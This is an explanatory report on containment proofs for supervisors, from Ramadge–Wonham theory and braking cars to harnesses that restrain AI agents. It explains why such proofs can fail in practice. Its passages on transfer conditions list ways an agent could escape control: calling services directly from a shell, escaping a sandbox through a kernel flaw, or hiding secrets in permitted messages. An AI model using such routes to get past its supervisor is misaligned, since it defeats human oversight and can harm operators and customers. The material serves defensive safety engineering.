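# Why a proof of containment does not rule out harm: omitted hazards, sensor errors and stale state

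## Supervisors, plant models and what a containment proof states

Supervisory control is the branch of control engineering that deals with *supervisors*, components that permit, block or replace another system's actions so that it never enters a state its designers have ruled out. For example, an emergency brake overrides a driver who has not reacted to an obstacle, and a program wrapped around an AI agent refuses a command that would delete a production database. A supervisor is usually much simpler than the system it restrains, and engineers can often prove mathematically that it does its job. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so even if it is correct, people can still get hurt where the real system differs from that description.

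Control engineers call the system under supervision the *plant*, whether it is a factory, a car or a computer network. In this report, the plant also includes the relevant surroundings, such as the road surface and anything on it in the case of a car. The *plant model* is the mathematical description that the proof is about. It consists of states and the events or motions that lead from one state to another. Each state records the facts the designer chose to track, such as a distance and a speed. A supervisor can prevent *controllable* events but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a machine breaking down, a message getting lost or a manager withdrawing an approval.

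*Harm* is injury, damage or loss in the world. A *hazard* is a condition of the real system that can lead to harm, such as a car moving too fast to stop in the distance available. A *forbidden state* is a state of the model that the designer has marked as never to be reached, usually because it is meant to represent a hazard or the harm itself. The *containment property* is that the supervised model never reaches a forbidden state, and a *containment proof* is a proof of that property, often one that a computer has checked line by line. The proof covers harms and hazards only as far as the designer's forbidden states represent them.

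### The Ramadge–Wonham framework

The standard theory of supervisors comes from the electrical engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), they reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to a search for the largest acceptable set of event sequences. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, sets out the theory in full.

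The plant model is a device G that generates events one after another. L(G) is the set of finite event sequences that G can produce. One of the survey's examples is a machine with three states: idle, working and down. From idle it can start, from working it can finish or break down, and from down it can return to idle after a repair. L(G) for this machine includes "start, finish, start, break down" but not "finish, finish". A supervisor is a rule that takes the sequence so far and returns the set of events allowed next. It may leave out controllable events but must include the uncontrollable ones.

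The designer writes down a specification K, a set of sequences that count as acceptable. Can some supervisor confine the plant to K? The answer turns on a condition called *controllability*. Write pre(K) for the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, and U for the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

pre(K)U ∩ L(G) ⊆ pre(K).

If an uncontrollable event follows any beginning of an acceptable sequence, and the plant model can produce the resulting sequence, then that sequence must also be the beginning of an acceptable one. Otherwise the plant could leave K when the supervisor cannot stop it.

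Suppose the specification for the machine is that it never breaks down. "Start" is then an acceptable beginning, but "start, break down" is in L(G) and violates the specification, so the specification is not controllable. The only way to meet it is never to start the machine. This solution is valid and typical of the theory. When K is not controllable, the designer gets the largest controllable part of K, which may be very small or empty.

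The calculation is easy to follow when the specification is just a list of forbidden states. Gu and Zhu (2026) give it in this form in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, a paper on supervisors for AI agents. The calculation starts with all the states that are not forbidden and deletes every state from which some uncontrollable event leads out of the set. Because other states may have uncontrollable events that lead to the deleted ones, it repeats this step until nothing changes. With finitely many states, the process must stop. The surviving set, W, is called a *fixed point* because another round of deletion would leave it unchanged. The supervisor permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a state in W.

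To prove containment, suppose the plant model starts in W. By the rule, any controllable event that the supervisor permits leads to a state in W. Any uncontrollable event also leads to a state in W, because the calculation deleted every state from which one could lead outside W. So the model never leaves W, which contains no forbidden states. If the calculation deleted the starting state, no safe supervisor exists for that model.

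Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that disabling every controllable event often solves the safety problem trivially. The theory's goal is therefore a *maximally permissive* supervisor, which blocks an event only when safety requires it. The supervisor built from W is maximally permissive. Under any other safe supervisor, the reachable states include no forbidden state and no uncontrollable event leads out of them, so they all lie inside W. Every event the other supervisor permits therefore leads to a state in W, so the supervisor built from W permits it too.

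Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. The animals could equally be two driverless vehicles in a factory. Some doors are for the cat and some for the mouse, and the supervisor can lock all of them except a cat door between rooms 1 and 3. Of the 25 ways to place the two animals, the five that put them in the same room are forbidden. The calculation also deletes two states in which the animals are still apart, the cat in room 1 with the mouse in room 3 and the reverse, because the supervisor could not stop the cat from walking through the unlockable door to the mouse.

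A second requirement is that both animals can always return to their starting rooms (2 for the cat, 4 for the mouse). This removes dead ends such as the state with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, from which every move leads to a meeting or a deleted state. The resulting supervisor keeps the mouse locked in room 4 when the cat leaves room 2, and keeps the cat locked in room 2 when the mouse leaves room 4.

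Real plants are larger. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states. Much of the later research went into better ways to store and divide such models, but designers are still under pressure to merge states or leave details out, and the proof covers only the details that remain in the model.

### Shields, barrier functions and software around AI agents

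In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, this kind of supervisor is called a *shield*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute it in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the learner's environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment moves, the system responds, and the system loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. The shield lets the learner choose freely among the moves that keep the game winnable, either by giving it a list of safe actions or by correcting an unsafe choice. In their example of a car heading for a cliff, the shield must slow the car long before the edge, because a car just short of the edge can no longer stop in time. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*,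 built such shields for a driving simulator, with distances up to 100 m in steps of 2 m, speeds up to 20 m/s and braking at 2 m/s². Their crossing scenario forbids states in which two cars reach the same position. Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly require their model to be conservative, meaning that it must allow for everything the real environment can do.

For systems that move continuously, control engineers use a *barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on a chosen safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, a system stays in the safe set if and only if h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary, where h = 0. The modern version extends the test to the whole set by requiring that, at each state x, some available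 control keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. The supervisor then picks the control closest to the ordinary controller's output that satisfies the inequality. Here the equations of motion are the plant model, the states with h < 0 are the forbidden set, and the theorem states that a supervised system that follows the model and starts in the safe set never enters the forbidden set. This assumes that the controller knows the state x, an assumption that *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) sets out to relax.

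The most recent supervisors restrict AI agents, each made up of a large language model and software that carries out the commands, or *tool calls*, that the model proposes. Gu and Zhu describe the agent's workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which marks move between places. A mark can stand for an approval or a unit of budget, and an action that needs an approval uses up the mark, so one approval can never authorise two deployments. The forbidden states are arrangements of marks that represent an operational hazard, and the uncontrollable events include tool results, human decisions and incidents. For an agent that releases software, the fixed-point calculation showed that if the supervisor can refuse nothing once a rollout has begun, the release may go live after an incident has frozen all releases. Safe deployment therefore needs a further step that the supervisor can still refuse, which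 a two-phase rollout provides.

Some of these proofs assume nothing about the AI. *Containment Verification* (2026) represents the AI only by the action it emits at each step, and its proof, checked in the verification language Dafny, covers every value that action could take. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise treats the language model as an adversary that may do anything. This is a strength, since nobody can predict in detail what a language model will propose. But a proof that covers every possible command still relies on a description of what each command does once it reaches the file system or the bank.

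### The braking car

A small example can show a whole containment proof. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The supervisor continuously receives the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and it can apply full braking. In the plant model, the distance shrinks at the rate v, and under full braking the speed falls at a constant rate b = 5 m/s² until the car stops. A state is forbidden if the car has reached the obstacle and is still moving (d ≤ 0 and v > 0).

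The supervisor does not intervene until the distance falls to v²/2b, and then it brakes fully until the car stops. At 20 m/s that distance is 400/10 = 40 m.

To prove that the car stops in time, define h = d − v²/(2b), the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. Suppose h is positive at the start.

1. As long as h stays positive, d is greater than v²/2b and so greater than zero. No forbidden state occurs, whatever the driver does with the pedals.
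2. Distance and speed change continuously, so h cannot jump from positive to negative. If it falls to zero, the supervisor acts at that instant.
3. Under full braking, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −b. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − (v/b)(−b) = −v + v = 0, and h remains at zero.
4. Throughout the braking, then, d = v²/2b. This is positive while the car is moving, and it reaches zero at the very moment the speed does.

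The model never enters a forbidden state, which is the containment property. From 20 m/s, the car needs 4 seconds to stop and covers 20 × 4 − ½ × 5 × 4² = 40 m in that time, so it comes to rest with its bumper exactly at the obstacle. A real brake would need a safety margin, which this example omits to keep the arithmetic simple.

This supervisor is also maximally permissive. A car doing 20 m/s at 39 m from the obstacle has not hit anything, but h is already −1 m, and step 3 shows that full braking cannot change that. The car would reach the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 39) ≈ 3.2 m/s. This state corresponds to the deleted states in the maze, because the supervisor cannot block the car's momentum, just as it cannot lock the door there. At 41 m, the driver still has a metre to spare, so the supervisor does not need to intervene.

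The example departs slightly from the original theory, because a Ramadge–Wonham supervisor disables events and does not force them, whereas this one forces an event by applying the brake. However, Wonham and colleagues note that the theory can model forcing when needed, and *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) shows that a most permissive solution still exists when supervisors may force events. One can also think of the supervisor as disabling coasting and accelerating, which leaves braking as the only option.

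### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether the model has the property, from *validation*, which is checking whether the model describes the plant. The four steps above verify the property for the car model. Anyone can check them, and no crash test could overturn them. Validation means finding out whether this car, with these tyres and on this road, slows down at 5 m/s², and whether the obstacle is really stationary. Algebra can't answer either question. If we use the 2 m/s² that Cano Córdoba and colleagues gave their simulated cars, every step of the proof still holds, and the braking distance becomes 100 m. Both proofs are valid, and only measurement can show which of them, if either, describes the real car.

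*Containment Verification* uses a chain of machine-checked steps to connect an abstract statement of safety to a detailed design and then to an executable program, which leaves little room for coding errors. The proof does not cover the quality of the specification, which the paper leaves to an empirical audit because there is no further mathematical object to prove it against. *Soteria* (2026), a framework that blocks tool calls that violate a specification, gets its first set of specifications from a language model that translates requirements into formal rules. A checker can establish that an agent's plan obeys those rules, but someone who knows the task has to judge whether they are the right rules.

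Ramadge and Wonham, who founded the theory, say in their 1989 survey that they assume the desired behaviour K is available and have not addressed the practical problem of obtaining it. In 2026, Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over from their net to the running system under four assumptions. They class two of these as "a modeling task", meaning that whoever writes the net must record every operational fact on which safety depends.

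## The conditions under which a proof about a model holds in the world

Gu and Zhu's four assumptions are *transfer conditions*, which make the model match the system closely enough for a containment proof to apply to both. Because the conditions are stated separately, anyone who deploys this kind of supervisor to restrain an AI agent can see what they are relying on. The same reasoning applies to a brake.

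### Matching real states to model states

In Gu and Zhu's theorem, the running system consists of the language model, the software around it, the tools and the services that the tools reach. A *concrete state* x includes all the system's data, files, credentials and messages. A model state M records only a few operational facts, such as one unspent approval and no freeze on releases. There are finitely many model states, but too many concrete states for anyone to list. The *kernel* is the software that holds and updates the current M.

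To compare the model with the real system, the designer decides which concrete states each model state describes. Write x ~ M when M correctly describes x. Many concrete states can correspond to the same M, since two systems with different files may have the same approvals outstanding. The relation ~ is a *simulation relation* if, whenever x ~ M and the real system moves from x to x′, the model can make a matching move from M to some M′ with x′ ~ M′.

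The model must be able to match whatever the real system does, but it may also contain moves that the real system never makes. These extra moves can make a supervisor stricter than it needs to be, but they can't make it unsafe. A conservative model, such as the kind Alshiekh and colleagues require for their shields, is therefore good enough for a safety proof.

The braking car shows how such a relation can hold or fail. Suppose a real car at distance D and speed V corresponds to the model state (d, v) when D ≥ d and V ≤ v, so that the real car is at least as far from the obstacle as the model car and no faster. If the real brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the correspondence holds throughout the braking. The real car never goes faster than the model car, so it travels no farther, and because the model car stops in time, the real one does too. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the correspondence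 fails almost at once. One second after both cars start braking from 20 m/s, the model car is doing 15 m/s and the real one 16. If braking starts at 40 m, the real car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) ≈ 8.9 m/s.

### The transfer theorem

Gu and Zhu count a concrete state as safe if no unauthorised action has taken place. Let x₀ be the real state at the start and M₀ the model state that the kernel holds at that moment. Their four conditions are:

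- A1, initial correspondence: x₀ ~ M₀.
- A2, step simulation: if x ~ M and the system then carries out an admitted tool call or undergoes an outside event, the kernel's updated state corresponds to the new real state. Internal steps, such as drafting text or receiving a refusal, leave M unchanged, and M must still correspond to the new real state.
- A3, safety reflection: if x ~ M and M is not forbidden, then x is safe.
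- A4, complete mediation: no other kinds of step occur. This has two parts. (a) Every consequential action that the agent brings about takes place only after the supervisor's check has admitted it. (b) Every outside event reaches the kernel through an authenticated report, and the kernel records it as an uncontrollable event that the model allows at that point.

The theorem states that if all four conditions hold and the supervisor keeps the model out of forbidden states, then every concrete state the running system reaches is safe. The proof shows by induction that after k steps the real state x_k corresponds to the kernel's state M_k, and that the supervised model can reach M_k.

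1. At the start, A1 gives x₀ ~ M₀, and the supervised model reaches M₀ in zero steps.
2. Suppose both claims hold after k steps. By A4, the next step is an admitted action, a reported event or an internal step.
3. If it is an admitted action, the supervisor has permitted it. If it is a reported event, the model allows it and no supervisor may block it. Either way, the kernel moves to a state that the supervised model can reach, and by A2 this state corresponds to the new real state.
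4. If it is an internal step, the kernel's state stays the same and so is still reachable. By A2, it corresponds to the new real state as well.
5. Both claims therefore hold after any number of steps. By the containment proof, the supervised model never reaches a forbidden state, so M_k is not forbidden. By A3, x_k is safe.

The containment proof is used only in step 5. Steps 1 to 4 show that the model keeps matching the system, and they depend only on A1, A2 and A4.

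### Five ways to lose the guarantee

To show that they cannot drop any of the conditions, Gu and Zhu describe five systems, each of which violates just one condition or one half of A4:

- Without A1, the kernel may start with an approval that no human gave. The agent can then spend it on a deployment.
- Without A2, the interface that translates the agent's request into a model event may confuse two databases. The agent asks to delete the production database, which customers depend on, and the interface treats this as a request to delete the staging database, a copy for trying things out. The supervisor admits the harmless event, and the tool carries out the harmful one.
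- Without A3, the set of forbidden states may omit those in which a credential has leaked. The model never enters a forbidden state, but the credential can leak anyway.
- Without A4(a), the agent may call the deployment service directly from a command shell and so avoid the supervisor altogether.
- Without A4(b), an incident may freeze all releases without the kernel receiving any report of it. The kernel then goes on admitting releases.

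In all five cases the supervisor works correctly according to its own model, and its log would show no violation. In the database case, the log would record a permitted deletion in staging. The examples show that harm can follow when a condition fails, but it doesn't have to. An agent that could bypass the supervisor might never do so.

Conditions A1 and A3 depend on whoever writes the model. A2 depends on the interface and the kernel, and Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice. For A4(a), engineers can use a *sandbox*, which confines a program to a restricted part of the computer, together with a trusted broker that alone holds the credentials the tools need.

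A sandbox can't enforce A4(b), which concerns incoming information. Some of that information arrives without special effort. The software that made a tool call receives the reply, and designers can make a human approval take effect only when someone enters it through the kernel's interface. But an incident happens elsewhere, and its source has to report it before the kernel admits the next action. If a reported event doesn't fit the model, the kernel stops admitting actions and alerts a human, but an unreported event can't trigger this stop.

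Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem covers only unauthorised actions. Gu and Zhu list harms that fall outside it. A properly approved software patch may contain a backdoor, a permitted message may carry a secret, and a human may approve a malicious file.

### A theorem about every action an AI could emit

*Containment Verification* contains a theorem of similar form about an agent framework, the software layer that turns a language model's choices into actions. At each step the AI emits an action a, which must belong to a fixed set of types. The layer responds with a *boundary event* e, an effect on the outside world such as reading a file. If the layer rejects the action, e has no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps from state s to state s′ are acceptable.

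The theorem concerns two descriptions of the layer, an abstract specification and a more detailed *operational model*, and it has two premises. One is that the abstract specification obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions. The other is that the operational model *refines* the specification, which means that:

- the initial states correspond;
- every detailed step has a matching abstract step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state;
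- if the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the detailed step obeys the detailed one.

To prove the theorem, we consider any run of the operational model, whatever AI produced its actions. We build an abstract run from the same actions, one step at a time, starting from the matching initial state. By the first premise, this abstract run obeys its policy at every step, so by refinement the operational run does too.

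Dafny has checked both premises for PocketFlow, a small framework with four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a designated folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

A machine can prove in *Containment Verification* what Gu and Zhu have to assume, because the theorem relates one formal description to another. Gu and Zhu relate their model to the running system itself, which no proof checker can take as input. To extend its result from the operational model to the deployed software, *Containment Verification* must also assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as a boundary event.

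| What has to hold | Gu and Zhu | *Containment Verification* |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | Written proof | Dafny proof |
| Initial states correspond | Assumption (A1) | Dafny proof, as far as the operational model |
| Steps correspond | Assumption (A2) | Dafny proof, as far as the operational model |
| Safety in the model means safety in the system | Assumption (A3) | Dafny proof that the abstract policy implies the detailed one; assumption that the detailed policy is the right one |
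| No action bypasses the supervisor | Assumption (A4a) | Assumption (effect exclusivity) |
| Outside events reach the supervisor | Assumption (A4b) | No separate condition, since the theorem is about outgoing effects |

*Containment Verification* lists three sources of failure in a deployed system. The refinement proof may fail, an outside effect may bypass the modelled interface, or the policy may not capture what people intended. Dafny rejects a failed proof, but it does not detect a bypass or an inadequate policy. The paper's experiments produced a policy that passed every check even though one of its rules applied to nothing.

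The *trusted base* is everything that must be right although nobody has proved it. It includes the detailed policy, the relations between the two descriptions, Dafny, Dafny's compiler to Python, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's actions to the verified program. To check the compiled program, the researchers ran it on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is good evidence that the compiler preserved the policy, but it is not evidence for effect exclusivity, because an effect that bypasses the program would not appear in its records.

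Effect exclusivity therefore depends on the layers underneath, such as the sandbox and the operating system, which engineers audit but have not proved correct. The paper cites Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost a decade. A program with such privileges may be able to escape its sandbox, in which case neither effect exclusivity nor A4(a) holds.

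The guarantee can be weak even when every effect passes through the interface. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the policy can't distinguish a harmless command from a destructive one. The paper therefore recommends narrow interfaces that don't offer the dangerous action.

### World assumptions, specification and requirement

Requirements engineering, the study of how to work out what a system should do, has an older and more general form of these arguments. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who developed it in the 1990s, distinguish three groups of statements. The *requirement* R describes what should be true in the world. The *specification* S describes what the machine must do at the points where it meets the world, such as its sensors and outputs. The *world assumptions* W describe how the surroundings behave, whatever the machine does. (This W is unrelated to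 the set of states in the fixed-point calculation.) The engineer has to show that

W, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from W and S together.

For the braking car, R is that the car never hits the obstacle. S is that the supervisor orders full braking as soon as the reported distance falls to v²/2b, and keeps the brakes on until the reported speed is zero. W contains the other assumptions the proof depends on: the reports are accurate and immediate, full braking slows the car at 5 m/s², and the obstacle stays where it is. S includes no condition on the road surface, so the supervisor can meet S on ice and the car can still hit the obstacle.

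If W is false, the proof gives no reason to expect R, even if the machine meets S. R may still turn out true, for instance because the driver brakes early. W and S must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory assumptions entail every requirement. A proof from contradictory assumptions is one kind of *vacuous proof*, which is valid but useless.

The formula helps to sort the transfer conditions. The condition that incident responders report every freeze is about the world, so it belongs in W. S includes the condition that the interface never confuses two databases, because this is about the machine. Engineers can test it or even prove it for a model of the interface. A3 connects the forbidden states with R. If the forbidden states omit something that R was meant to prevent, no work on the machine will establish A3.

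Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, writes in a column quoted by the computing blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, most software accidents would have happened even if the software had met its specification perfectly.

### Smith's argument: models are partial and actions are not

Some critics have argued that no proof can reach the physical system at all. The computer scientist and philosopher Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, presented his version to a symposium on accidental nuclear war. It runs as follows:

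1. A program works from a model of its surroundings, and every model leaves out most of what is there. It has to, since nobody could use a complete description.
2. The program's actions take place in the surroundings themselves, including everything that the model leaves out.
3. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of the model.
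4. The proof therefore establishes nothing about whether the model includes what matters in the surroundings.

Smith concludes that computer scientists should say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof shows only that two descriptions agree. He adds that simulations have the same limitation, because programmers build them from the same kinds of model.

Smith's main example is a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody had proved this system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem, because a specification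 based on the designers' model would have left out the moon too.

Smith also gives a much simpler example of a specification that doesn't capture what its author intended. Suppose a program must take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, but the author wanted 2 and 7. If the author rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

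He still considers proofs useful. To attempt one, programmers have to spell out the model, and in doing so they often discover mistakes. But he thinks a proof can only add to experience of the system in real use, not replace it.

### Fetzer's argument: a running program is a physical process

The philosopher James Fetzer went further three years later. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that a general and completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory. Three of his critics summarised the argument in three steps, which the logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reprinted in 1989:

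1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can provide this for an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but not for a program that a machine can execute. A computer is a physical system of causes and effects, and knowledge of such systems comes from observation and is never certain.
3. There is therefore little to gain, and much to lose, from trying to guarantee the reliability of programs in this way.

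Fetzer accepted the summary, on the understanding that step 1 described what the advocates of verification believed. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published him, accused him of inventing the goal of an absolute guarantee. But Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be found by deduction from its text. Barwise quoted this sentence without the words "in any given environment", and a reader complained. Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection applies. If it means a model, the deduction is possible, but it is only as useful as the model.

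Ladkin (2019) gives a quick rebuttal of step 2 in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verification compares a program with a specification, and any real program running on real hardware provably meets a specification that is always true, so verification is possible. The logic is sound, but the practical worry remains because a specification that every program meets rules out no harm.

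The three critics who wrote the summary gave a more substantial answer, treating verification as a physical science that aims for highly accurate prediction. They argued that an electronic gate does not always behave like the logical function it implements, but the difference is very small, and anyone who rejects mathematical models for that reason must also reject physics. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. That concession leaves a dispute about how well the models fit physical systems, rather than whether proofs can bear on those systems at all.

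### Where the models fit well and where they don't

Barwise accepts that a theorem about a model is not, by itself, a theorem about the thing modelled. He calls confusing the two the "Fallacy of Identification" and finds it on both sides of the debate. But all applied mathematics depends on models matching the things they describe, and people are often justified in trusting that match. Models of computers are better than most, because engineers build the machines and understand how they work.

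Barwise is much less confident about the environment. He thinks a full proof that a computer system is correct needs two parts. The first proves that the program carries out its algorithm, relative to a model of the computer. The second proves that the algorithm achieves the real task, relative to a model of the environment, and people seldom attempt it. He observes that many so-called bugs in finished programs are situations or uses that the designers did not anticipate, rather than programming errors. A model of the environment may have to include what users believe, what they want and whether they can handle a mouse quickly and accurately.

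It seems right to consider the computer and its surroundings separately. Fetzer aimed his objection at the computer, where it is weakest, because a computer usually behaves very much like its model. Smith's objection is about the surroundings, and the replies to Fetzer do much less to answer it. A supervisor for a car or an AI agent has to deal with both objections.

### Testing the assumptions

Supporters of verification reply that once an assumption is explicit, people can address it. Paulson (2017), a computer scientist at Cambridge, says that validating a model complements the proof, with methods that range from professional judgement to systematic testing. He rejects the idea that a proof makes testing unnecessary. He argues that a model may leave things out as long as it includes what people are most concerned about. For instance, attackers can break many security systems without defeating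 the encryption, so it can make sense to assume that the encryption is unbreakable and look for weaknesses elsewhere. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he adds that engineers must address every such assumption somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification.

A team can test Gu and Zhu's conditions. To check A1, it can compare the approvals in the kernel at start-up with those that people actually gave. For A2, it can ask the agent to delete a database in a test environment and see which one disappears. For A4(a), it can try to reach the deployment service from the agent's own shell, and for A4(b), it can declare a mock incident and see whether the supervisor still admits a release. None of these tests requires understanding how the language model makes its choices.

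The theorem also narrows the search for the cause of an accident. If a supervised agent has carried out an unauthorised action, at least one of the four conditions was false or the supervisor was unsafe on its own model. A sound containment proof rules out an unsafe supervisor, so investigators can concentrate on the conditions. Without the proof, they would also have to consider every sequence of permitted actions that might have led to the accident.

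But unlike the proof, a test covers only some of the steps the system will ever take, and A2 and A4 are claims about all of them. A3 is even harder to test, because a team can check whether the model forbids credential leaks only after someone has thought of them. The designers at Thule in effect assumed that only missiles would return such a signal. If anyone had written that assumption down, a single test at moonrise could have refuted it.

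## Hazards that the plant model leaves out

Engineers can test an assumption once someone has stated it. The hardest gaps to find are those where the model has no state or event for the cause of the harm, so there is nothing to test. The braking car example shows how such a gap differs from an inaccurate number.

### Wrong numbers and missing pieces

Suppose the designers assumed full braking of 5 m/s², but a wet road allows only 3. The supervisor starts braking 40 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at √(400 − 2 × 3 × 40) ≈ 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h. The proof goes wrong at step 3 because the supervisor calculates h with b = 5 while the car slows at only 3 m/s². As a result, h changes at the rate −v + (3/5)v = −0.4v and drops below zero. With b = 3 in the model, the supervisor starts braking at 400/6 ≈ 67 m, and the same four steps prove that the car stops in time.

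Now suppose the road is dry and the brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s², but a pedestrian steps out 10 m in front of the car while the obstacle is still 60 m away. If h is now measured to the pedestrian, it drops at once from 60 − 40 = 20 m to 10 − 40 = −30 m. Step 2 relied on the distance changing continuously, and no value of b can make the model's distance jump. Even if the supervisor brakes immediately, the car hits the pedestrian at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 10) ≈ 17.3 m/s. To stop in 10 m, it would have to slow at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary tyres can't do.

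To repair this model, the designers have to add the event of a pedestrian stepping out. The resulting supervisor must limit the speed to √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s wherever someone might step out 10 m ahead, even before anyone appears.

An omission, then, is a gap that no choice of constants can close. There are three kinds:

- A missing event is something the real plant can do that the model has no event for, such as the pedestrian stepping out.
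- A missing state variable is a fact on which the harm depends and which the model doesn't record. The car's state consists only of d and v. If hard braking causes a lorry to run into the car from behind, no pair (d, v) describes that collision, so the designers couldn't forbid it even if they wanted to.
- A harm missing from the forbidden set is one that the model can express but nobody has ruled out. Suppose the obstacle is a queue of traffic just beyond a railway crossing. The supervisor brings the car to rest behind the queue, on the rails. The model has states for "stationary, less than 5 m from the queue", but the designers never marked them as forbidden.

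A model can omit the same harm in different ways, depending on how the harm comes about. If the credential leak in Gu and Zhu's examples needs an action that the workflow doesn't permit at that point, it is missing only from the forbidden set, and designers can add it. But if the secret travels inside a permitted call, the model has no variable for it, so adding forbidden states won't help.

Omissions are also harder to detect than wrong numbers. Engineers can compare the result of each brake test with b, but a thousand tests on an empty track may all agree with the model without showing that it leaves out pedestrians.

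### A press with a gate

A small automaton shows how a correct proof can fail to rule out harm when the model omits one event. A factory press has a gate that keeps hands out while the press runs. The model has four states, defined by whether the press is running and whether the gate is open. At first the press is idle and the gate is closed. The event *start* sets the press running, *finish* returns it to idle, and *open-gate* opens the gate. The supervisor can block *start* and *open-gate* but not *finish*. The operator opens the gate only at the end of the job, so the model needs no event for closing it. The forbidden state is "running with the gate open".

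The fixed-point calculation begins with the other three states. The only uncontrollable event, finish, leads from "running, gate closed" to "idle, gate closed", so the calculation deletes nothing and W contains all three. The supervisor disables open-gate while the press is running and disables start while the gate is open. The supervised press can run and stop as often as the operator likes, but it can never run with the gate open, which completes the containment proof.

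In a real factory, a worker may lever the gate open with a bar to free a jammed part. We therefore add an uncontrollable event, *gate forced open*, which can happen whenever the gate is closed. The system can now reach the forbidden state in two steps, *start* followed by *gate forced open*, because the supervisor permits *start* and cannot prevent the gate from being forced open.

When we repeat the calculation, we must remove "running, gate closed" from W, because an uncontrollable event leads from it to the forbidden state. "Idle, gate closed" can stay, because forcing the gate open there leads only to an idle press with an open gate. W now contains only the two idle states, so the supervisor must disable start. Any other safe supervisor must disable it too, since nothing can hold the gate shut after the press has started.

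A press that never runs is useless, so engineers would change the plant, for example by fitting a switch that cuts the drive as soon as the gate moves. If the press stops before a hand can reach it, forcing the gate moves the plant from "running" to "idle, gate open", and starting is safe again. The engineers could instead keep the original proof by assuming that nobody ever forces the gate, but the proof would then exclude the case in which people get hurt.

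### Adding and removing behaviour

The press illustrates an asymmetry that holds for safety properties in general. Fix a supervisor S, and write L(S/G) for the set of event sequences that the plant G can produce under it. Containment means that none of them leads to a forbidden state. If a second plant G′ can do less than G, then

L(S/G′) ⊆ L(S/G),

and every sequence of the supervised G′ is one that the proof has already covered. Removing behaviour therefore can't break the property. If G′ can do more than G, there are sequences that the proof never considered, and a single bad one is enough to break it.

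Behaviour that the plant model omits can be harmless. For example, the model omits a power cut that stops the press, but this event only takes the press from "running" to "idle". Engineers can calculate which deviations from the model a given supervisor tolerates.

The asymmetry applies only to safety. Removing behaviour can break other properties, such as whether the system can finish its work, as with Gu and Zhu's software-release agent.

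### The release agent and the freeze

The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, requests a human review and rolls out the new version. An incident can freeze releases at any time. A state is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze. Gu and Zhu computed the maximally permissive supervisor for five versions of this model, each with about 30 states.

One version of the plant model lets the supervisor prevent a rollout from completing. In this version, 28 of the 30 states are safe, and the agent can deploy. Gu and Zhu consider it optimistic because, in practice, the deployment infrastructure completes a rollout by itself once it has begun. The model therefore omits the possibility that a rollout finishes without the supervisor's permission.

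With completion reclassified as uncontrollable, the model still has 30 states, but only 26 are safe. The calculation deletes the states with a rollout under way, because an incident followed by completion would lead from them to a forbidden state, and the supervisor can prevent neither event. Any safe supervisor for this model therefore has to stop the agent from starting a rollout, just as the press supervisor had to refuse to start the press.

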